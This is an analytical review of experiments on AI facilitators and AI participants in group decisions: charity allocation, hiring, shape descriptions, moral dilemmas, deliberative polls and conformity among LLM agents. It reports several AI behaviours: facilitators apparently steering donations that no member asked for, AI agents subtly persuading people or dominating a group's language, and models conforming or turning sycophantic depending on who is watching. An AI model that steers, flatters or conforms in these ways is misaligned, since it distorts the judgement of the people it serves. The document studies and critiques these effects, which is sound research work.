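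The statistical evidence for anchoring is thin. Parisi and colleagues found larger shifts for charities on which unaided participants disagreed more, as would be expected if groups anchored on outliers. But averages also vary more by chance when individual figures vary more, so the same pattern would appear even if the facilitators had no influence. The researchers also link the restating of proposals particularly to the summarising facilitator, but the larger fall occurred under the principles facilitator, which mostly asked questions. Anchors can also pull in either direction, so anchoring would explain a fall for the women's fund only if the outlying proposals for it were mostly low.

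Another transcript suggests that a facilitator can also influence a group in more mundane ways. GPT-5 mini opened by offering three ready-made splits, and one member replied "option b". Later, a member called Swan asked for 40-40-20 and added that the 20 was for the rainforest. GPT-5 mini entered 40 for the rainforest, so its next combined proposal gave that charity 21% instead of the correct average of 14%. Time ran out four seconds later, before anyone could object. One mistake does not establish a pattern, but an experimenter could count such errors in every transcript. An experimenter could also test anchoring directly by having the facilitator restate outlying proposals in a random half of the discussions and leave them out of the rest.

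### The hiring experiment

The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, in which the main outcome was the choice itself, gives firmer evidence that a facilitator can change a decision. The task was a hidden profile, in which members have to pool their facts to find the best candidate. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. This table counts those ratings by who could see them at the start.

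| Who saw the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1 only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 only | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Member 3 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With the shared ratings included, member 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A, member 2 sees three for B, and member 3 sees three for C. If member 1 reveals what she knows about A, member 3 counts four exceptional ratings for A and should switch. Member 2 counts three for A and three for B, and remains undecided until member 3 reveals A's other exceptional rating. For all three to prefer A, members 1 and 3 must both share what they know about A, and member 2 must combine it.

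#### When the AI spoke

The AI had three ways to intervene, each aimed at a known weakness of group discussion.

| Intervention | What raised its score | What the message did |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several topics at once, or members repeating themselves | Listed the ratings mentioned so far for each candidate |
| Nudge | A member silent for eight to ten lines, or speaking only in generalities | Invited a member to contribute more |
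| Devil's advocate | Quick agreement with no objections | Made the case for a rival to the group's favourite |

The system checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored each intervention from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. The scoring guide described 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one. Recent interventions lowered the scores, which kept the AI from repeating itself. If the highest score exceeded 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of under 75 words, which the system discarded if someone had posted in the meantime.

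The study compared two versions of an AI facilitator with unaided discussion, with 46 groups in each condition. In the public version, one facilitator wrote to the whole group. In the private version, each member had a separate assistant whose messages nobody else saw. With each version, 26 groups (56.5%) made the correct decision, compared with 15 (32.6%) without an AI. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few groups, its true size could be much smaller or larger.

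#### Where the improvement came from

The AI was not given the candidates' ratings, but the public facilitator's prompt listed which attributes each member held privately, so it could identify member 1 as the person to ask about mentorship and teaching. Each private assistant had the same information about its own member. A person chairing a real meeting rarely has such a list. The summaries also counted the exceptional ratings that members had mentioned for each candidate, and the right answer depends on that count. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the counting.

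A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, so the AI could raise the success rate by improving the group's judgement or by making it more united. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report imply that 23 unaided groups voted unanimously, compared with 37 in the private version and 38 in the public one. The share of unanimous groups that chose correctly hardly changed, at 65% without an AI, 70% in the private version and 68% in the public one. Most of the improvement therefore came from groups that would otherwise have stayed split. These groups mostly united behind A, since the private version produced 14 more unanimous groups than unaided discussion and 11 more correct decisions. But unanimous mistakes also rose somewhat, from 8 groups without an AI to 11 in the private version and 12 in the public one.

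The two versions seem to have helped in different ways. Groups with the public facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, against 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private assistants revealed 1.9, not a significant increase, but they repeated commonly known facts only about half as often as unaided groups did. An exploratory analysis counted the groups in which at least two members had seen enough by the end to identify A. There were 18 such groups among the unaided and only 13 among those with private assistants, yet groups with private assistants made many more correct decisions. The assistants may have helped members act on what they heard, perhaps by repeating facts that counted against a member's first preference.

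The experiment cannot show which intervention mattered most, because groups received several together. Nearly everyone saw a summary, while nudges reached 22% of participants in the private version and 59% in the public one. As in the charity experiment, members' shares of the talking did not become more equal. Participants rated the public facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some users of private assistants disliked the idea that the AI was telling each member something different.

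Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues in which AI facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their accuracy. Córdova's team suggests that its own system did better because it matched each intervention to a specific problem and timed it to the conversation. Nobody has yet tested that explanation by running both systems on the same task.

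### Why the two experiments differ

In the hiring task, a single fact can give someone a reason to change their vote. A facilitator that gets member 1 to mention mentorship gives the other two members information they didn't have. The charity donors, by contrast, all read the same descriptions, so they disagreed mostly because they cared about different things. A facilitator could draw out every reason for preferring oceans or orphans without changing any donor's preference.

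Whether a task has a right answer also affects how to judge the AI's influence. The facilitator in the hiring experiment steered its groups much more strongly, raising the rate of unanimous votes for A by 24 percentage points. This seems harmless because the task's rule makes A the best candidate. No such rule determines how much the Global Fund for Women should get, so its fall of 5.5 points is neither an improvement nor an error, but nobody in the group asked for it. The hiring result shows that an AI without a vote can change what groups decide, which makes the charity finding more believable than it would be alone. It doesn't show that an AI caused the women's fund in particular to lose money.

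Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. Córdova and colleagues used GPT-5, while Parisi and colleagues used a smaller, faster model in their comparison with unaided groups. The hiring discussions lasted at least five minutes, with a median of nearly eight, whereas the charity discussions stopped after five. The charity facilitators also had no list of who knew what. A cleaner comparison would use the same facilitator in all groups but give donors private facts about the charities, such as how one of them spends its money, in only some of them. It would also be closer to most real decisions, in which people disagree about both the facts and what matters.

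### Learning to facilitate several tasks

If facilitation depends this much on the task, an organisation might need a different prompt for every kind of meeting. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to have a model learn one set of rules for three kinds of meeting. In an open discussion, groups talked about a contested policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, without having to agree. In a negotiation, they formed a coalition and divided up to $10 among its members. In a consensus task, they chose one charity to receive $3.

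The researchers first collected 432 conversations from 144 groups of three, using an AI facilitator with a prompt that they had written specially for each task. The learning system, called GUIDE, then built its own rulebook from nothing in 30 rounds:

1. One model reads ten conversations, along with the participants' survey answers and comments, and draws lessons about what helped and what annoyed people.
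2. Another model adds, edits, merges or deletes rules in response.
3. At selected moments in a separate set of conversations, a facilitator with the new rules and one with the old rules each decide whether to speak and what to say. An AI judge picks the better choice without knowing which is which.
4. The system credits or blames the individual rules behind each choice, drops rules that do more harm than good or go unused, and turns the failures into lessons for the next round.

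Facilitation has no score that a computer can check, so the results depend on the judge. Twenty people compared pairs of choices at 50 moments, and the judge matched their majority view 80% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An earlier judge reached only 0.29 and led the system to write a rule that the facilitator must speak at fixed intervals, which none of the human raters had wanted. The raters agreed with one another only 47% of the time, so even a judge that matches the majority well represents a middle view among people who differ a lot.

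The finished rulebook has 53 rules. At 736 moments from conversations new to the system, the judge preferred GUIDE's choices to those made with the specially written prompts 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. This comparison is biased towards GUIDE because the same judge had shaped its rules but not the prompts.

#### GUIDE with new groups

The researchers then tried the rulebook with 154 new groups. The AI facilitator sent 25% fewer messages and used 29% fewer words than it had with the specially written prompts. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and comfort in speaking up rose slightly, from 4.63 to 4.69. Psychological safety, the main measure, rose from 4.62 to 4.67, and feeling heard also rose slightly, but both of these increases could be due to chance.

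Liu and colleagues conclude that the new rules preserved the groups' results, but they base this on finding no significant difference, which does not show that the results were equal. Unanimous choices of a charity fell from 88.2% to 83.8%, and the share of negotiated deals whose figures added up correctly fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. Deals that added up to less than the available money, such as a three-way split of $10 that came to $9, rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138. This increase was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but it makes sense that a facilitator that speaks less would catch fewer mistakes.

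The comparison was also not randomised. The researchers recruited the two sets of groups separately, and the second set was already more sceptical of AI facilitators. When the researchers adjusted for that scepticism, participants' ratings of how useful the facilitator was for making the discussion productive were still lower for GUIDE. Every group had a facilitator, so the lower friction shows at most that GUIDE was less irritating than the earlier prompts.

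Several of the learned rules would guard against the kind of influence suggested by the charity experiment. Under these rules, the facilitator should treat the first concrete proposal as one of several, prefer questions to ready-made numbers, and refuse to make the final choice. Other rules could add pressure. For example, when one member's demands hold up a deal, the facilitator should restate what the group will lose without one, which gives that member a reason to yield. None of these rules was tested for its effect on which charity a group chose. In the open discussions, opinions moved towards the proposed policy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale in both sets of groups, but there were no unaided groups for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether the facilitator contributed to the shift.

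One learned rule conflicts with the hiring experiment. Under this rule, the facilitator may test shallow agreement but should leave rapid, enthusiastic agreement alone, because participants experience further probing as stirring up conflict. The facilitator built by Córdova and colleagues became more likely to argue for a rival candidate when agreement came quickly and without objections. In a hidden profile, three people can agree quickly and happily on the wrong candidate. None of GUIDE's tasks gave members private facts, so it had little chance to learn how harmful such agreement can be. The training would need to include groups whose members know different things before a hiring committee relied on rules learned this way.

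## When AI participants dominate a group

An AI participant is supposed to hold positions and argue for them, unlike the facilitators that may have steered donations in the experiment by Parisi and colleagues. It dominates a group only if its influence on the result exceeds its share of the membership, which is a fifth for one AI in a group of five.

A participant can talk the most without dominating the decision. GPT-5 mini wrote far more than the charity donors did, but that doesn't show that it changed where any of the money went. Talking more may well help a participant influence the outcome, especially a verbose or assertive delegate, but a member can also settle the outcome with one early proposal.

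A participant can gain a large share of the influence by being right as well as by dominating the discussion. If a member of the hiring committee reveals a decisive fact and brings everyone round to her candidate, she has far more than a third of the influence, and nobody would want her to have less. An experimenter can separate accuracy from dominance by giving an AI the right answer in half the groups and a wrong one in the rest. If groups follow it only when it is right, they are probably weighing its evidence. If they follow it equally often either way, its influence doesn't depend on the evidence.

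Persuasion changes what people believe, but a group can go along with a member without believing anything new. An AI can also persuade one of its four colleagues and still lose the vote.

### How to detect dominance

Researchers can check who moves towards whose position. For budgets, the ratio *w* measures this. For texts, they can measure how far each side's wording moved towards the other's starting position. They can also trace the words and ideas in the final text back to the members who first used them.

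Researchers also need a comparison with groups that had no AI. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) describes a suitable design that uses a moral ranking task. Members rank the options alone, discuss them for ten minutes to reach a shared ranking, and then rank them alone again. Some groups consist of three people, and others of two people and an AI whose presence the researchers don't disclose. The all-human groups show how discussion changes rankings without an AI, and the last private ranking shows whether members believe the shared result or just went along with it.

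### The shape-description experiment

Chen and colleagues used all three approaches in their experiment with the abstract shape. Each group had 24 players, some of them AI agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can also process images. In each of the 40 rounds, two randomly paired players each wrote one English sentence about the same figure, then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score. People earned more when the sentences were more alike, and the agents were prompted to maximise the same score. People knew a partner might be an AI.

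The game suits a study of dominance because there was no correct description and every player wrote one sentence per round. An agent could not prevail by knowing the answer or by writing more often.

| Agents | People | Final agreement | Change from all-human group | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% | Agents, but not significantly |
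| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% | People |

Final agreement is the similarity between two players' last descriptions, averaged over all pairs. Chen and colleagues identify three regimes, depending on the share of agents in the group. When there are only a few agents, they adapt to the people and help them converge. When agents make up a third or a half of the group, neither side fully adopts the other's way of describing the shape, and agreement falls. At 75%, agreement recovers, but the group converges on the agents' way.

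The groups with 3 and 18 agents reached about the same level of agreement, but on very different descriptions. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. On a scale from 0 to 1 for comparing the figure to something in the real world, the descriptions averaged 0.80 with 3 agents and 0.05 with 18. Chen and colleagues argue that the geometric descriptions are a worse basis for communication, because people find concrete images easier to remember and reuse.

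Part of the recovery at 75% comes from how the score works. The 18 agents form 153 of the group's 276 possible pairs, while the six people form only 15. More than half of the score therefore measures agreement among the agents, which were alike from the start.

#### One group per condition

The experiment had 127 human participants but only one group in each condition, so its significance tests can measure variation within a group but not how much one group of 24 would differ from another under the same conditions. One all-human group might settle on a rabbit and another on a kneeling man, and one might agree more closely than the other by chance. An 8% difference between two single groups is therefore weak evidence that a few agents help.

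The fall in agreement has better support. Chen and colleagues ran two more groups in which a third of the players were agents using the same model with altered instructions. Agreement was about as low in one as in the original group with agents, and even lower in the other, so all three ended with much less agreement than the all-human group.

#### A third of the members and 60.7% of the words

Chen and colleagues report that agents making up a third of the group contributed 60.7% of its final words. That sounds like 1.8 times their share, but the figure already allows for the size of each side. The researchers took the words that appeared in all of the last five rounds, found when each word first appeared, and counted its uses over the three rounds beginning then. If agents used a word *u*ₐ times and people used it *u*ₕ times, and *p*ₐ and *p*ₕ are their shares of the group, the agents'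 score for that word is

*s* = (*u*ₐ / *p*ₐ) / (*u*ₐ / *p*ₐ + *u*ₕ / *p*ₕ).

A score of 0.5 means that both sides contributed in proportion to their numbers. Suppose the eight agents made 7 of the early uses of a word and the sixteen people made 9. Dividing each count by that side's share of the membership (one third and two thirds) gives 21 for the agents and 13.5 for the people, so the score is 21/34.5, or 0.61. The agents were 33% of the members but made 44% of the early uses, about one and a half times as many per head as the people. This is a smaller imbalance than the headline figure suggests.

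Although the agents supplied more than their share of the words, they supplied less than their share of the ideas. To measure ideas, the researchers grouped descriptions with similar meanings and applied the same formula to the groups. When a third of the players were agents, the ratio of the ideas score to the words score was about 0.6, which implies an ideas score of about 0.36.

When agents were half the group, the ratio was 1.24. The words score rose with every increase in the number of agents, so it was at least 0.61 here, and the ideas score was at least 0.75. These results are the clearest sign of dominance in the experiment because the two sides had equal numbers. When agents were 75% of the group, their ideas score reached its maximum of 1, but large majorities usually prevail anyway.

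In every group where agents made up at least a third of the members, people also moved further towards the agents' language than the agents moved towards theirs. However, the measure is biased towards this result. People's first descriptions varied more than the agents' did, so people started further, on average, from the centre of the agents' descriptions than agents did from the centre of the people's, and had further to move.

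#### Why the agents prevailed

The agents were copies of one model, so they started with similar sentences, while each person started with a different one. In the first 20 rounds, people also adopted their partners' wording significantly more than agents did. A person who met several agents in a row would see much the same description each time, and making their own wording more like it was a sensible way to earn more.

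Chen and colleagues mapped who had moved towards whom and found that agents and people had similar distributions of personal influence, although a few unusually influential agents appeared at 50% and 75%. The agents' advantage came mainly from starting with similar opinions. A company that puts three assistants built on the same model on a committee may therefore be adding something closer to one repeated opinion than three independent ones.

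The researchers tested this explanation by changing the agents while keeping them at a third of the group.

| Agents | Final agreement | Ratio of ideas score to words score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| More accommodating | No significant difference from standard | 0.34 |
| More persistent | 0.483 | 1.30 |
| Weaker model (7 billion parameters) | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Telling the agents to imitate their partners lowered the ratio of their influence on ideas to their influence on words. Telling them to keep their own wording raised the ratio but somewhat reduced agreement. The ratio can also rise because influence on words falls, so the increase doesn't prove that persistent agents supplied more ideas. With the weaker model, agreement was slightly higher than in the all-human group. Chen and colleagues think the weaker agents could not keep their descriptions consistent enough to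 draw others toward them.

Consistency also seems to matter when participants exchange arguments. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), senior group members noticed that an AI's dissent shifted with the group's consensus and found it less credible as a result.

#### Resistance to AI partners

After the game, people reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner was human, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. When they thought a partner was an AI, their ratings were about half a point lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the similarity of the descriptions. They gave higher ratings to descriptions close to the group's norm. As the number of agents grew, the norm moved towards the agents' descriptions, so this preference increasingly favoured the agents.

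With 18 agents, people even preferred the descriptions from partners they took for AI, but they agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with 3 agents did. The 18-agent group had only six people, so the reversal needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the members of such a group converge on a result they don't much like.

Resistance of this kind helps only if people know which partners are AI. The bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues showed that a label alone can change how people treat a partner, but without labels people are nearly guessing. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI teammates into text chats with 786 people. Participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also called 28% of the humans AI. They relied on signs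 such as fast replies and scripted-sounding language, which were poor guides to who was human. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that hiding an agent's identity suppresses a tendency that protects people's own conventions.

### From shapes to budgets and constitutions

The game rewarded people for matching their partners, so someone who switched from "rabbit" to "triangle" lost nothing. A charity donor who agrees to give the orphans 20 fewer points loses something she cares about, so she should be harder to persuade. Players also could not argue, and they never saw the group as a whole. An AI that can give reasons might influence a budget more than these agents influenced players' choice of words, or it might provoke objections that the game didn't allow.

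The experiment is more relevant to drafting a constitution, where members have to agree on wording and often accept an adequate phrase to avoid delay. If several drafting assistants favour the same abstract phrases, those phrases could spread before anyone has argued for them. The comparison is still imperfect, because wording matters less in a description of a shape than in a legal text, where replacing "must" with "should" can remove a duty.

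Another reason for caution is that the participants came from universities in China and wrote in English, which was probably a second language for most of them. They might have borrowed less from the agents if they had written in their first language.

### Moral pressure from one AI

Moral questions give people more reason to resist. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a participant hears other people give a wrong answer before giving their own. They assigned 165 people to a control group or to one of three sources of influence. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of them, the source gave a scripted answer that contradicted common moral views.

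In one condition, six actors on a video call all gave the same answer. In the other two, a synthetic voice that participants believed to be an autonomous AI gave an answer, either alone or with one or two sentences of justification.

The researchers measured conformity by the distance between people's answers and a set of reference answers, with a smaller distance meaning more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 with the six actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The difference between the six actors, who gave no reasons, and the single AI that did was not significant. But no condition had a single person giving the same reasons, so the effect may be due more to the reasons than to the AI.

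The index also needs checking. Venerina and colleagues write that the reference answers came from the control group, whose views the script contradicted. If that is accurate, a small distance from those answers would mean that people had resisted the script.

Participants spoke their answers aloud and also entered them on a private form. With the six actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that didn't. Much of the participants' agreement with the actors was therefore only public. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, but people who ignored the AI would also have given the same answer aloud and in writing. If the researchers are right, a secret ballot would protect a group from social pressure, but not from an AI that had already convinced its members.

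### A seat at the table

The design of a meeting can also change how much influence an AI has. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* uses the term "social prominence" for the degree to which a group treats an AI as a member whose contributions matter. In the study, 18 pairs held video calls with a spoken AI agent that could join in unprompted and subtly persuade them. Each pair tried three layouts. In one, the agent sat at a virtual round table and could speak at any time. In another, it sat outside the table until someone invited it in. In the third, each person had to leave for a private room to consult it.

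When the agent was in the shared space, pairs cooperated more and examined its contributions more critically. They also felt obliged to engage with it, which gave it more chances to influence them. When the agent was in a private room, each person could decide which of its ideas to pass on. But people also used it to strengthen their own side, and they didn't notice it persuading them because the persuasion came as support for what they already thought.

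Removing the AI from the discussion therefore doesn't remove its influence, and may make that influence harder to trace. Two members who privately consult the same model could return with the same idea, and the group might mistake it for two independent opinions. Eighteen pairs are enough to show such patterns but too few to estimate how often they change a decision.

An AI participant can also have too little influence. In November 2025, researchers at the University of Canberra ran *Robots in the Room*, a series of six one-hour discussions about balancing environmental responsibility with personal freedom. Each group usually had four people and Pepper, a humanoid robot connected to generative AI. Asenbaum and Savini report in *AI Participants in Democracy* that Pepper expressed a defined view of its own.

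The facilitator's account, *Pepper, I see you put your hand up*, describes a robot that could barely keep its place in the conversation. Pepper needed a direct question to recognise its turn, then often paused for five to fifteen seconds. When it stayed silent too long, the group moved on. The facilitator argues that the pauses gave people time to think, and that Pepper still participated equally because everyone took its contributions seriously. But that doesn't show that Pepper had a proportionate fifth of the influence. Showing that would require comparing members' views before and after the discussion, and comparing the group with others of the same size without a robot. Much of Pepper's weakness came from slow speech, which better hardware and faster models could fix.

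### When influence is objectionable

Evidence that an AI changed people's minds doesn't show whether it should have. If a member changes her mind because the AI corrected a mistake about what a policy costs, the AI has helped her. Judging the influence by its direction doesn't resolve the question, because supporters of a tax rise will approve of an AI that persuades people to back it, and opponents will object.

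In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging an AI's influence by comparing it with a process that people on both sides could accept. They use the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again.

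They argue that such a poll avoids the main worries about AI persuasion. It doesn't belong to either political side, exposes people to facts and objections they would otherwise miss, and changes minds mostly through reasons that people recognise as good. If an AI moves opinion on many questions in the same direction that deliberation did, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable. If it moves opinion in a different direction, somebody should find out why.

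The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and used 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They assigned three quarters of the participants to discuss proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and the rest to talk to a model about travel. About 44% of those who discussed proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

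Across the proposals, the average changes were positively associated with the changes in the earlier polls. The travel group showed no such association, so talking to a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't explain it. The six models had similar effects, with no significant differences after correction for multiple tests. So although the agents in the shape experiment all ran on one model, mixing models from different companies might not give a group as many independent views as it appears to, at least on political questions.

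The AI conversations didn't reproduce all the effects of deliberation. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points, but it hardly changed after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but didn't test this.

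#### Objections to the standard

Hewitt and colleagues concede that no deliberative poll is free of bias, since somebody chooses the experts and writes the briefing. The idea that deliberation makes influence legitimate comes from Western liberal democracy, and all their data are American. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll.

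An AI might also do better than the poll. If it gives people an important fact that the briefing omitted, they may move the opposite way for good reason, yet the AI would score worse on the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating each large divergence individually and advise developers not to train models to match the polls. These replies are reasonable, but they make the benchmark more useful for flagging possible problems than for judging whether an AI's influence was bad.

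A high correlation can also hide a consistent push in one direction. Suppose deliberation changed support for four proposals by +4, +2, −2 and −4 points, and an AI changed it by +6, +4, 0 and −2. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, even though the AI's are two points higher for every proposal. The correlation would also be perfect if the AI doubled every change. Anyone using the standard should therefore compare the size of the changes as well as their pattern.

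The benchmark also cannot detect dominance in a group, because it measures private conversations with individuals. An AI could shift the opinions of every member of a village council in the direction a deliberative poll would have, and still supply nearly all of a plan that the members would not have written themselves. If the plan depends on what the members value, a good match with other people's deliberation doesn't show that the members made the choice themselves.

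## When AI participants follow the majority

An AI participant that doesn't dominate a group can still fail it by voting without forming its own judgement. Majority-following means adopting a position because most others hold it. Suppose a committee of four people and an AI discusses lowering the voting age to 16. Three of the people are in favour, one is against, and the AI votes in favour. The AI may have followed the majority, but several other kinds of behaviour, such as weighing the arguments, could produce the same vote.

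The AI might be applying a rule that the group chose. If the members agreed to decide by majority, an AI that records the decision as a yes is doing what they asked. The Habermas Machine also picks statements by a majority rule, though its revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. The AI might instead have learned something from a supporter, such as how 16-year-olds had voted in countries that let them vote. Or it might be sycophantic and agree with whoever is speaking to it. In that case, it would switch to no as soon as the lone opponent asked for its opinion.

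An experimenter can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Why the AI sides with the majority | What should change its answer |
|---|---|
| It applies the group's rule | A different rule |
| It learns from others' evidence | Better evidence, even from one person |
| It follows the majority | A different head count with the same evidence |
| It is sycophantic | A different person asking |

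The number of people who hold a view can be evidence for it. If three people looked up a fact separately and found the same answer, it makes sense to agree with them. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if all three heard it from the same source. On a question of values, a majority shows what most people want but not whether they are right to want it.

### Conforming for information or for approval

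Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where people treat others' views as clues to the right answer, from normative conformity, where they go along to be accepted or to avoid conflict. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for both in six models. They used a question with no right answer, which was whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room. In the prompt, they gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that all the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. The model then voted, and the researchers repeated each version 120 times.

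With four such colleagues, four of the six models switched more often when the prompt described a named ballot than an anonymous one. The colleagues' opinions were the same either way, so information can't explain the difference. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect its performance evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models tested, responded to neither.

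The colleagues existed only in the prompt, which also assigned the model its private preference. A model that writes what a person would plausibly do in such a meeting would produce the same pattern. This hardly matters for a committee, because an AI that votes differently when its vote is on the record is a less independent voter whatever the cause. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that larger groups swayed models more, but that a group's credibility label, such as "experts", mattered more than its size. Such a label is weaker evidence than a reason, because anyone who writes the prompt can add it.

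### Conformity in groups of AI agents

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic measurements in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They simulated groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same model and each supported one of two opinions. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents and their opinions, and prompted it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had random names and no memory, and the prompt didn't mention the chosen agent's previous opinion.

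If *N*ₐ agents support the first opinion and *N*ᵦ the second, the state of a group of *N* is

*m* = (*N*ₐ − *N*ᵦ) / *N*,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion nearly always fitted one S-shaped curve:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

The function tanh is a standard one that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own lean towards the first opinion.

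Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time. This rises to 92% if three quarters of the group support that opinion, and drops to 17% if three quarters oppose it. A group of 50 agents that starts with more than about 30 on the second opinion will therefore tend to move further towards it and settle with about 48 there, even though each agent would lean towards the first opinion in an evenly divided group.

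This trap exists only if *β* is above 1 and the lean is weaker than

*h*꜀ = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *β* = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so a model with a stronger lean would bring the group back to its preferred opinion from any starting point.

#### What the groups ended up holding

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, followed a large majority on one question but not on another. Groups that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on it and others on self-identification. When 45 did, virtually all groups settled on biological sex classification. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups always returned to renewables.

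With Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck on the opinion the model leaned against in more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The share was about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with about 95% of agents on the opinion the model leaned against. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs where groups stayed on that opinion from those where they moved away from it. Larger models usually followed the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was large in only one of the three families compared.

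Agents that joined only temporarily could also have a lasting effect. In one run on the gender question, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined the 50 ordinary ones, and the group still held that opinion after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents produced no lasting change.

The researchers tested three models with five wordings of the prompt, including one that described a group discussion and one that described a survey. The S-shape appeared with every wording, but *β* and *h* shifted enough that a group might be trapped under one wording and recover under another. The general tendency is therefore well supported, but the percentages depend partly on the prompt. Some prompts almost instruct agents to conform. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents conformed in public 55% to 65% of the time although 80% privately opposed the policy. However, the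 dissenters had been instructed to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

"Misalignment" in the title of the paper by De Marzo's team is also a strong word. It means that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would have chosen if it had started evenly split, which is harmless when the choice is between "coffee" and "tea". The agents saw a list of opinions without reasons, and the researchers had switched the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it to a minimum, so an agent had little to respond to except the number of opinions on each side. An AI on a real committee would also see other members' arguments and remember its own.

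Keeping groups small may not do much to prevent this, though. In an earlier experiment by De Marzo and two colleagues, Llama 3 70B stopped reaching consensus in groups of more than about 50. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-analyses that result and attributes the limit to counting. Agents recognised a 75% majority at every group size, but found it harder to tell which side was ahead in a long, nearly even list, a difficulty that doesn't arise in a committee of five.

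### Drift towards a model's default view

The lean *h* can pull an AI away from the majority as well as towards it. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They set up debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration between AI agents with Republican and Democratic life stories, and added a "default" agent told only that it was an American. After each round, the agents privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

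The default agent's ratings stayed the same, and the partisans moved towards them. On every subject except immigration, the default view was close to the Democratic one, so the Republican agents moved the most. Ordinary compromise would not explain why the partisans drifted in the same direction when the default agent was absent, or why Republican agents grew more moderate even when they talked only to other Republicans. People in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme, as a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England found.

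To test what caused the drift, the researchers retrained one of the models on 2,000 of its own answers written from a Republican point of view. The default agent's ratings shifted, and so did the debaters', though their life stories had not changed. This is good evidence that the drift came from the model. But the study used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, and current models may hold an assigned position better.

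An AI that drifts during a discussion can move away from the human majority. For example, if four conservative members ask an AI with a liberal default view to help make their case, it may drift away from all four of them. An observer who checked only whether the AI followed the majority would mistake this drift for independence.

#### Biases that appear only in groups

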